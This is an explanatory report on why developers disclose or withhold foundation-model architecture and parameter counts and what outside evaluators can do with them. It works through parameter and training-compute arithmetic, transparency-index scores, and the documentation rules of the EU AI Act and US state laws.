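# Disclosing the Architecture and Parameter Count of Foundation Models to Support Third-Party Evaluation

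## Architecture, parameter counts and outside evaluators

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a large and varied body of data so that it can serve many purposes. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots. A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its architecture is the design of the computation that uses those numbers. It specifies the kinds of layers, their number and width, how they connect and how often each one runs.

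Some developers publish their models' architecture and parameter counts, but several leading companies keep most details of their models private, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The information available to outside evaluators who want to test a model or check its developer's claims therefore varies widely between developers. What could they do with a model's architecture and parameter count that they cannot do by testing its answers alone, and does the gain outweigh developers' reasons for secrecy? Architecture and size need separate answers, because evaluators who know one often cannot work out the other.

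### From tokens to a parameter count

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a family of architectures. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a table, called the input embedding, with a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The length of each row is the model's width. A model of width 4,096 represents every token, at every stage, as a list of 4,096 numbers.

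These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts them in turn. The number of layers is the model's depth. In the standard design, a layer is an attention block followed by a feed-forward block.

The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how relevant every earlier token is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. This is how a pronoun late in a sentence can pick up the name it refers to. The block uses four matrices (grids of parameters). The query and key matrices produce the numbers that are compared to determine relevance, the value matrix produces the information that moves, and the output matrix blends the result back into the token's list of numbers.

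The feed-forward block processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's list of numbers to a larger inner width, a simple non-linear function transforms the result, and a second matrix shrinks it back. Many recent models add a third matrix that also expands the list, and its output acts as a gate, scaling each number in the first expanded list up or down.

After the last layer, an output embedding converts the final list into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities of the next token. A model that produces text one token at a time from the tokens before it is called a decoder.

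A model's parameter count can be calculated from its dimensions. For example, an illustrative decoder has about 6.7 billion parameters if it has 32 layers, a width of 4,096, four square attention matrices per layer, three feed-forward matrices per layer with an inner width of 11,008, and separate input and output embeddings for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
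| Input embedding | 32,000 × 4,096 | 131,072,000 |
| Attention, all layers | 32 × 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 2,147,483,648 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | 32 × 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 | 4,328,521,728 |
| Output embedding | 32,000 × 4,096 | 131,072,000 |
| Total | | 6,738,149,376 |

The total is about 6.74 billion parameters. Real models also contain small sets of scaling factors between the blocks, but two sets per layer and one at the end would add only about 266,000 parameters here, which would not change the rounded total. Nearly two thirds of the parameters are in the feed-forward blocks. Doubling the number of layers would roughly double the total, to 13.2 billion. Doubling both the width and the inner width would roughly quadruple it, to 26.4 billion, because the matrices in each layer would double in both dimensions.

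Evaluators cannot work out a model's architecture from its total parameter count. If a developer built only 8 layers but made them twice as wide, with an inner width of 22,016, the layers would hold as many parameters as before, and the larger embeddings would bring the total to 7.0 billion. Most people would call both of these "7-billion-parameter models", but one passes each token through 32 successive layers and the other through 8. The total also cannot be used to work out the number of attention heads, because in this design splitting the same matrices into more heads adds no parameters. For a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers more than once before it produces a token, even the amount of arithmetic cannot be worked out from the total. The illustrative decoder would have 6.74 billion parameters whether it ran its layers once or twice, but the second pass would about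 double the arithmetic.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The illustrative decoder is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. A layer in such a model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token.

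If each feed-forward block in the worked example were replaced by 128 experts of the same size, with the router picking four for each token, the total would rise to about 556 billion parameters, but only about 19.7 billion would be active. The total largely determines how much memory the model occupies. The amount of arithmetic per token depends largely on the active count, since each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition.

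Mistral Large 4, announced by the French company Mistral AI in October 2026, is a current example of a model with published total and active parameter counts. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Mistral Large 4*, lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, plus a 1.6-billion-parameter image encoder. The Austrian site news.at, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports from the model card (the summary document that accompanies a model) that each step uses four of 128 experts, plus one expert shared by all tokens. Four of 128 experts is about 3 per cent, but nearly 5 per cent of the parameters are active. The shared expert explains part of the difference, and the attention matrices, which ordinarily run for every token, should also contribute.

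At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, Large 4 takes up about 2.1 terabytes. "Trillion-parameter model" therefore accurately describes what someone has to store to run it, but 49 billion is the better figure for the work it does on each token.

The two sizes are only loosely related in other open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The figures below come from a comparison in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

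| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | 4.7–5.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 4.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |
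| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 320 billion | 18 billion | 5.6% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro stores about 1.5 times as many parameters as Large 4 but uses about the same number per token. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is much larger than GLM-5.3-Flash by one measure and slightly smaller by the other. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced dense models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters alongside a mixture-of-experts model with 41 billion active and 675 billion total. The dense 14-billion model uses nearly as many parameters per token as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which stores about 39 times as many. A parameter count alone is therefore ambiguous, because it may be the total or the active count, and without the architecture a reader cannot tell whether the two differ.

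A smaller ambiguity is which components to count. For the 675-billion model, NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* (2025) divides the 41 billion active parameters into 39 billion in the language model and 2.5 billion in the image encoder, so someone interested only in text would use the lower number. Developers also sometimes give different figures for the same model. Mistral AI's launch announcement, *Mistral Small 4*, gives that model 6 billion active parameters out of 119 billion, while the documentation page *Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives 6.5 billion. According to news.at, the model card for Large 4 gives about 52 billion active parameters rather than 49 billion. The image encoder is too small to explain the whole gap, which probably reflects a different counting rule. Discrepancies of this size (6 to 8 per cent) matter little for most purposes, but an evaluator who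 mistook Large 4's total for its active count would be off by a factor of about 20.

### Evaluators and their access

A third-party evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims about it. Academic researchers are the most numerous, and historically they have worked mostly on models whose parameters, data and methods were open, according to Casper and colleagues. Contracted testers such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, examine a model under an agreement with its developer, often before release. Auditors check a company's claims and practices against a standard. Regulators and other public bodies can sometimes use legal powers, and some run their own tests. According to Mistral, as reported by news.at, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing open and closed models to understand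 their cyber abilities.

The boundaries between these groups are not sharp, and "audit" in particular is used broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reserves the word for rigorous verification of safety and security claims, and evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessment today falls short of that. According to the paper, it relies on public information and publicly accessible products, and developers who give further access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. These contracts can give the developer a substantial say over the timing and scope of the work and over what the evaluator publishes.

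Outside evaluators of the same model may be testing different versions of it. In the weeks before it released Large 4's weights, Mistral planned tests with security specialists, selected partners and public authorities, according to *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. These testers were to receive a version with fewer content restrictions and stronger cybersecurity abilities. An academic using the ordinary service in those weeks would have tested a different version.

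The usual terms for an evaluator's level of access come from software testing, and Casper and colleagues define them for AI models. With black-box access, an evaluator can only write inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs. This is enough to run standard test sets and to try by hand to provoke harmful answers, but Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous audit. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token, or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

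White-box access gives an evaluator everything inside the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (measures of how the output would shift if a given number changed slightly), and the ability to fine-tune it, or train it further. The evaluator can use gradients to search for inputs that break the model's safeguards, study the mechanism behind a behaviour, or fine-tune the model to check for abilities that its ordinary answers do not show. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box access", in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In principle, this provides the scientific value of access without the risk of theft.

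Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer trained the model, including the data and code it used, how it deploys the model, and what its internal tests found. This can range from a short model card to full records of training and testing. It is a separate kind of access rather than the highest level on a scale that starts with black-box access, because someone with only outside-the-box access can scrutinise the developer's methods and data but cannot prompt the model. White-box access includes the weights but not the training data.

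A published architecture or parameter count is outside-the-box information, as are documentation and hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses and the model does not learn, such as the number of layers. A developer can therefore disclose the architecture and parameter count without giving anyone a new way to run the model. White-box access largely reveals them anyway, but an evaluator with only black-box access has to ask the developer or estimate them.

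### A design, a number and a set of weights

A developer can publish a description of a model's design, its parameter count or its weights. These are quite different disclosures, though news coverage often treats a model as either "open" or "closed".

Descriptions of architecture vary widely in detail. The documentation for Large 4 says that it has a "granular Mixture-of-Experts architecture". This phrase identifies the family but omits the depth, width, inner width, attention matrix shapes and vocabulary size needed to redo a calculation like the one above. A parameter count without the architecture is equally incomplete. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, is correct, but from it alone a reader could not rule out a dense model that does about 20 times as much computation per token.

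Anyone who downloads a model's weights can add up its parameters and work out most of its design, because the files list each matrix with its shape. The shapes don't show some details, such as the number of attention heads or the number of times a block repeats. Developers normally publish these in a configuration file and code alongside the weights, and nobody could run the model properly without them.

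On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 through its programming interface, which let outside software query the model on the company's servers. The documentation gave both parameter counts. Mistral released the weights on 29 October. For the 23 days in between, outsiders knew the model's size and the broad type of its architecture but had only black-box access to it.

The weights that Mistral released also differed from those of the preview. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, three more weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful answers) raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28 to 41 per cent. Mistral describes the change as further training and still gives the model's size as one trillion parameters. Models with the same name and published size can evidently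 perform quite differently, so those two details are not enough to identify which one somebody tested.

Even a release of weights has limits. The licence for Large 4 allows further training and commercial use, but news.at reports that a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to offer the model as a service, and for that reason distinguishes the licence from a classic open-source one. The weights also do not include the training data or a record of the computing used in training, which an evaluator has to get from the developer's documents or work out from the design.

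## What developers disclose and what the law requires

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic public record of which developers publish their models' architecture and parameter count. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have produced three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. For each edition they choose major developers, look at one flagship model from each, and check what the company has made public against 100 indicators. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company has disclosed its model's size, with a written standard for a sufficient answer. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. Details it shares only in private, with a regulator or a contracted tester, do not count toward the score.

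### How the index scores size and architecture

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) gave one point for disclosing a model's size and one for disclosing its architecture. To earn the size point, a company had to state the size of every component of its model, normally as a number of parameters, to one significant figure. The architecture point was easier to earn because any clear description counted, even an incomplete one.

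Five of the ten companies earned the architecture point, but only two earned the size point. Meta and Hugging Face earned both, for Llama 2 and BLOOMZ. Google, Anthropic and Stability AI earned only the architecture point. The other five, including OpenAI, earned neither. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 technical report that it would not disclose the model's architecture or size, citing competition and safety.

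The standard for disclosing architecture was less demanding than the one for size, so the scores do not by themselves show that companies guard size more closely than design. A company could probably have earned the architecture point with a sentence or two describing a transformer, which would tell an evaluator far less than a parameter count. The index also measures what companies state, which can be less than what outsiders can find out. Stability AI received no point for size, presumably because it had not stated the figure in the required form, although the weights of its model, Stable Diffusion 2, were public and anyone could have counted the parameters.

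The 2024 edition kept all 100 indicators. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), kept 9 unchanged, derived 36 from older ones and added 55 new ones. Size and architecture, which used to earn separate points, are now part of one indicator called "basic model properties", which also covers the model's input types, output types and components. A company earns the point only if it discloses all five.

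The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the index, is the published scoring sheet for OpenAI's o3. The scorers found the model's input and output types and a little about its components in OpenAI's documentation, but nothing about its size or architecture, so they gave it a zero on this indicator. A company that described its architecture in full and withheld only the parameter count would also get a zero, so readers have to check the scoring sheet to see what a company withheld.

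The standard for disclosing size is also lenient. The scorers accept one significant figure, so "1 trillion parameters" would suffice for any model between about 950 billion and 1.5 trillion. The written standard does not distinguish total from active parameters, so the developer of a mixture-of-experts model could presumably earn the point by reporting either.

Wan and colleagues added a much harder indicator, "deeper model properties", which requires a company to describe the architecture in enough detail for an outsider to implement the whole model. A configuration file for a public training library is enough, but the phrase "granular Mixture-of-Experts architecture" would not qualify. The required detail is close to what an evaluator would need to redo the parameter calculation in the previous section.

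### What companies disclosed in 2025

These two indicators belong to a group of four called "model information". The other two are model dependencies (whether the company names any models from which it derived this one) and benchmarked inference (how much computing and time the model needs for a specified task on specified hardware). Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four. The average score for the group across the 13 companies was 38 per cent.

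Wan and colleagues give each company's score for the group and, for three of the four indicators, the number of companies that satisfied each. Five satisfied detailed architecture, seven satisfied dependencies, and two, IBM and Writer, satisfied benchmarked inference. Only seven companies scored anything, so all seven must have earned the dependencies point, which is Anthropic's single point. Only one assignment of the remaining points matches the other companies' scores.

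| Company | Flagship model | Public weights | Points out of 4 | Basic properties (including size) | Detailed architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 3 | Yes | No |
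| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 1 | No | No |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | 0 | No | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 0 | No | No |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | 0 | No | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | 0 | No | No |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 0 | No | No |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 0 | No | No |

The five companies that released their weights all described their architecture in detail. Of the eight that kept their weights private, only Writer disclosed the basic properties, and none gave a detailed architecture. So detailed descriptions are available mainly for models whose design an outsider could largely recover from the downloaded files anyway. Companies published almost nothing about the design of closed models, for which evaluators have no other direct source.

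The same pattern limits what outsiders can calculate. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for their final training runs. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta did not, but they published the size and design of their models, which outsiders can use as a starting point for estimates. For the other seven, the public record included neither the training compute nor the full set of basic properties.

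These results are for particular models, and a company's practice can differ from one model to the next. Seven of the companies reported on their own practices. Each of the seven chose its flagship model as of May 2025 in consultation with the index team, based on the model's capabilities, the resources spent on it and its effect on society. Mistral's zero is for Mistral Medium 3, a closed model, but the company published total and active parameter counts for Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. Google publishes the sizes of its open Gemma models, and OpenAI gave parameter counts for the open-weight gpt-oss models it released in August 2025. Companies that build both open and closed models tend to disclose the design of only the open ones.

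### Why the average fell

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a 17-point decrease in the average score across all 100 indicators, from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 (its abstract gives 40, and the index's website 41). However, company behaviour was only one of three things that changed at the same time.

Wan and colleagues write that earlier editions awarded points for disclosures that were not useful, such as a statement that a language model can generate text, and that they deliberately made the indicators stricter. Only nine indicators stayed the same, so a company could have published the same documents in both years and scored lower in the second.

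The set of companies also changed. The team scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and they received 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine companies, which the team had also scored in 2024, averaged about 49, so leaving out the four new companies removes about half of the fall. This comparison is still imperfect because the 2024 average covered 14 companies, some of which are absent from the 2025 edition.

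Companies also cooperated less in 2025. All nine returning companies had prepared their own reports in 2024, often including information they had never published before. In 2025, seven of them did, and the index team compiled reports for the other two, Mistral and Anthropic, and for the four newcomers (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, partly because they can publish new information to earn a point, and possibly also because outside researchers miss things. An AI agent that searched alongside the researchers found material they had overlooked on between 8 and 17 indicators for each of the six companies. The researchers added its relevant findings before scoring, but some omissions probably remain.

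Some companies did become less open. Wan and colleagues cite AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ operations) but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. These drops seem too large to be explained by stricter wording alone, since Amazon lost only 2 points and IBM and Writer gained. The index results can't establish a trend for size and architecture, because both the companies and the question changed between 2023, when two of ten companies earned the size point, and 2025, when six of thirteen earned the combined point.

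### The October 2026 audit of open models

A more recent audit, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), examines whether developers keep up their disclosure from one release to the next. It covers only models whose weights are public. The 41 entries come from 17 model families, and each is a release or a group of variants documented together. The search for reports ran up to 29 August 2026. The audit classes 27 entries as open-weight and 14 as open-source or reproducible, meaning that their developers also released training code and enough data, or information about data, to support reproduction.

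They took 24 indicators from the 2025 index, all concerning pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. They applied these to each developer's technical report and related official documents. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to make a provisional judgement on each indicator, and both authors then checked every judgement against the sources.

None of the 24 indicators concerns the model's size or architecture. Islam and Zaman left out both "basic model properties" and "deeper model properties", and their "data size" indicator refers to the amount of training text. Their audit therefore doesn't show how many developers publish parameter counts. The omission matters little for these models, since anyone can count the parameters from the weights. The audit measures how much evaluators still lack when they have the weights.

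The average entry in the audit met 8.9 of the 24 requirements. Open-weight entries averaged 5.2, with a range of 1 to 10, and open-source entries averaged 16.1, with a range of 14 to 18. According to the audit, the gap is partly built in, because releasing code and data both defines the open-source group and earns points. The open-weight average is more informative. It shows that developers who release all of a model's parameters typically document about a fifth of what the audit looks for in its pretraining.

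Only two of the 41 entries satisfied the requirement to report the compute used in the final training run, and only two satisfied the requirement to report how long training took. None satisfied the requirement to report overlap between the training data and the tests used to measure the model. Some developers reported hours of chip time or benchmark checks but gave too little detail to earn the point, so a zero does not always mean that a developer disclosed nothing.

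Islam and Zaman made 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases in ten model families. The score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Developers lost credit for an indicator 38 times and gained it 28 times. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and later ones scored 5, 4 and then 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Llama's scores went from 10 to 6 to 8. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from a project that publishes its data and code, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three points, including one for its computing hardware, and lost three others, including the one for training compute.

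A developer could lose a point without withdrawing a document or changing its practice, because Islam and Zaman credited information from an earlier report only if the developer explicitly stated that it still applied. They also examined what was available in 2026 rather than on each release date, so older models had had more time to accumulate documentation. The second author checked existing judgements instead of making independent ones. The sample favours well-documented models because inclusion normally required a technical report.

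An evaluator can know exactly how many parameters a model like DeepSeek-V4-Flash has but very little about how the developer trained it. For a closed flagship model, the public record usually contains neither the parameter count nor a description of the training.

### The EU AI Act's documentation duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document a model's size and architecture but seldom requires them to publish either. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new general-purpose AI models (broadly, foundation models) to keep two sets of documentation. One is available on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The other is for downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model.

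Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation for regulators, and Annex XII does the same for downstream providers. Both list the architecture and the number of parameters in the same words. Annex XI also covers the design specifications, the key design choices and the reasons for them, the computing used in training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If a model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable and far-reaching models, the provider must also describe, where applicable, how the model's software components fit together.

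Independent researchers and the public get no access to either set. Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of the content used for training, but that summary need not mention the model's size or design. The scores in the index are therefore compatible with full compliance. Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, and all four score zero for model information. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher overall than other companies, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

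### The Model Documentation Form

The Act does not specify how detailed the architecture description must be or how precisely a provider must state the parameter count. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills this gap with a template called the Model Documentation Form. Each field lists the recipients entitled to see it. Four fields concern size and architecture.

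| Field | What the provider enters | Regulators | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | A general description, such as "a transformer architecture"; about 20 words recommended | On request | Yes |
| Design specifications | The key design choices, with reasons and assumptions; about 100 words recommended | On request | No |
| Total model size | The number of parameters, to at least two significant figures | On request | No |
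| Parameter range | One of eight ranges | Have the figure above | Yes |

The provider records the exact parameter count on the form when it places the model on the market, but keeps it on file unless the AI Office requests it. A national authority that needs the figure goes through the AI Office. Downstream providers receive their part of the form without asking, and can request more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to meet their own legal duties. Under the Code, the provider normally has 14 days to respond.

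The ranges are 1 to 500 million, 500 million to 5 billion, 5 to 15 billion, 15 to 50 billion, 50 to 100 billion, 100 to 500 billion, 500 billion to 1 trillion, and more than 1 trillion parameters. They are reasonably informative for small models. The 6.74-billion-parameter decoder in the previous section would fall in the 5 to 15 billion range, whose upper end is three times its lower end. The ranges give very little information about the largest models. Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 would both fall in the top range, although Kimi K3 is more than two and a half times as large.

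The form also has no field for active parameters. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would both fall between 500 billion and 1 trillion total parameters, although GLM-5.3 uses 2.5 times as many for each token. Their developers publish both total and active counts, so anyone can compare the two models without the form. A company building on a closed model of similar size would have only the range, and could not tell from it how much computation the model does per token.

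A 20-word description of architecture will give a reader little more detail. A provider could write that its model is "a decoder-only transformer" and leave out whether it is dense or mixture-of-experts, how many layers it has, and whether it runs any of them more than once. Regulators also receive a longer field on design specifications, but its 100 words must cover reasons and assumptions too, which leaves little room for dimensions. The form therefore requires much less detail than the index's indicator for detailed architecture, although it requires more precision on size, since regulators can obtain two significant figures and the index team accepts one.

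Article 53 provides a legal basis for giving downstream providers less, because it makes the duty to inform them subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. On a narrower reading, Annex XII requires the number of parameters itself rather than a range. The Commission has assessed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, so the AI Office is unlikely to object to a range from a signatory that follows the form.

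Signing is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not contain the form. Both companies must still meet the requirements of the annexes and show in another way that their documentation is sufficient.

### The open-source exemption

The Act gives developers one direct incentive to publish a model's architecture. Article 53(2) exempts a provider from preparing the documentation in Annexes XI and XII if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters, including the weights, together with information on the model's architecture and use. A developer that publishes the parameter count and a detailed design but withholds the weights is not exempt, nor is one that publishes the weights under a restrictive licence.

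The licence condition excludes some well-known open-weight models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model does not qualify for the exemption if particular uses require a separate commercial licence. Mistral Large 4 probably does not qualify, because a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to offer the model as a service.

The exemption also does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds a threshold, so developers of the largest open models must give the AI Office full documentation regardless of how much they publish. This makes sense for evaluators because Annex XI also covers training, which developers of open-weight models document poorly.

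### Parameter count as a legal criterion

The Act also treats parameter count as evidence of whether a model is general-purpose. Recital 98, in the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should be considered to have significant generality. In self-supervision, a model learns from the data itself, for example by predicting the next word, without labels added by people. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create obligations, and the Commission's guidelines rely mainly on training compute and what the model can generate, rather than parameter count.

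Annex XIII lists the number of parameters first among seven criteria for deciding whether a model has systemic risk. The Commission can use these criteria to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The other criteria are the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the input and output types, the results of capability tests, the reach among business users, and the number of registered end users. The annex sets no threshold or weight for the number of parameters and does not specify whether to count total or active parameters. In the mixture-of-experts models that now lead the open-weight field, the total can be about 20 to 35 times the active count.

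The Commission can use a model's parameter count in a legal decision even though the public may never see it. A company that contested a designation would be arguing partly about a number that independent researchers could not check.

### The Commission's enforcement powers

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92 and require a provider to take measures under Article 93. Article 91 gives the Commission the most direct way to learn a model's size and architecture, because it can request the documentation that providers must already keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance.

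Under Article 101, a provider that refuses to supply information, or intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine gives the figures in the form more legal weight than those in a launch announcement. They could still be wrong, and a regulator cannot check them using the completed form alone. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and to obtain access to the model for them, which is one way an outside evaluator could see these details.

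Outsiders may not learn when the Commission uses its power to request information. The Act does not require it to announce requests, and under Article 78 it must protect the trade secrets it receives. If the AI Office obtained a closed model's parameter count, the index would still record a zero for that model.

Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. Every model in the 2025 index came out before the 2025 cut-off.

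### US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, does not require developers to disclose a model's architecture or parameter count. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing, regardless of parameter count. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report with the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the company. This list includes only one of the index's five "basic properties", output types.

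Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and add to each report a summary of their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer might mention a model's size when explaining its reasoning, but the law doesn't require it. Developers can redact these frameworks and reports to protect trade secrets.

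New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the California law after amendments in 2026. It also covers risk frameworks, release reports and incidents, and does not list architecture or parameter count among the required disclosures. A separate California law, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, but not a description of the model.

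A company that releases the same closed model in California and the EU must keep its exact parameter count on file for the AI Office, but can leave it out of the report it publishes in California.

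## Estimating training compute and energy use from a model's design

The EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to decide which developers have extra duties. Few developers publish this number. Outsiders can estimate it if they know the model's architecture, its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, but developers often don't publish the token count.

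### Six operations per parameter per token

During training, a model processes each token in a forward pass, which predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so the forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition.

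The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications of the same size for every one in the forward pass. One calculates how the prediction error depends on the matrix's parameters. The other calculates how it depends on the matrix's input, which the layer before needs for its own adjustment. That makes four more operations per parameter, or six in all. If N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens, then training compute C is approximately:

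C = 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this approximation for dense models, where N counts all parameters except the embeddings. For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters.

The formula seems to work well when its inputs are known. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, applied it to Anthropic's early models and got results close to published figures. DeepSeek-V2 shows why the choice of N matters. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report gives 21 billion active parameters out of 236 billion, and 8.1 trillion training tokens. With the active count, 6ND comes to 1.0 × 10²⁴, the same figure used by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. With the total count, it would be about 11 times as high.

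The formula leaves out some computation, including the comparison of tokens in the attention blocks. This step involves no parameters, and the computation it needs depends on the length of the training sequences. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) includes it in a longer formula that also needs the model's depth, width and inner width. For the 6.74-billion-parameter decoder in the first section, attention between tokens would add about 16 per cent if the training sequences were 4,096 tokens long, and would more than double the total at 32,768 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues count half as much computation for this step. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), researchers typically drop this term, and some include the embeddings in N while others leave them out. Including the embeddings changes the result for the example decoder by about 4 per cent.

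### A worked example

Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters and 1.05 trillion in total. Suppose that Mistral trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a number chosen for this example and not supplied by Mistral.

- With the active count: 6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion = 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- With the total count, which is the wrong input: 6 × 1.05 trillion × 30 trillion = 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. An estimate based on the total parameter count is almost 19 times that threshold and also exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, while an estimate based on the active count is 12 per cent below the EU threshold.

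That estimate is too close to the 10²⁵ threshold to settle the model's legal status, because the token count is a guess. The model would reach the threshold at 34 trillion tokens, and developers have trained much smaller models on 36 trillion. With 12 trillion tokens, it would have needed 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Knowing the architecture removes an error of about a factor of 20, but an evaluator would still need Mistral's token count to determine whether the model reaches the threshold.

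### Layers that run more than once

A looped transformer repeats a block without adding parameters, so a compute estimate has to count that block's parameters each time it runs. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, count the usual six operations per parameter for layers that run once. For the repeated block, they count two per parameter for each forward loop and four for each loop that the backward pass goes through. The two loop counts can differ because developers often save compute by running the backward pass through only the last few loops.

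The table applies this rule to a hypothetical model with 49 billion active parameters, half of them in a repeated block, trained on the same 30 trillion tokens.

| Design | Operations per token | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated layers | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 8.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Block runs twice, backward pass through both loops | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Block runs four times, backward pass through the last loop only | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
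| Block runs four times, backward pass through all four loops | 7.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

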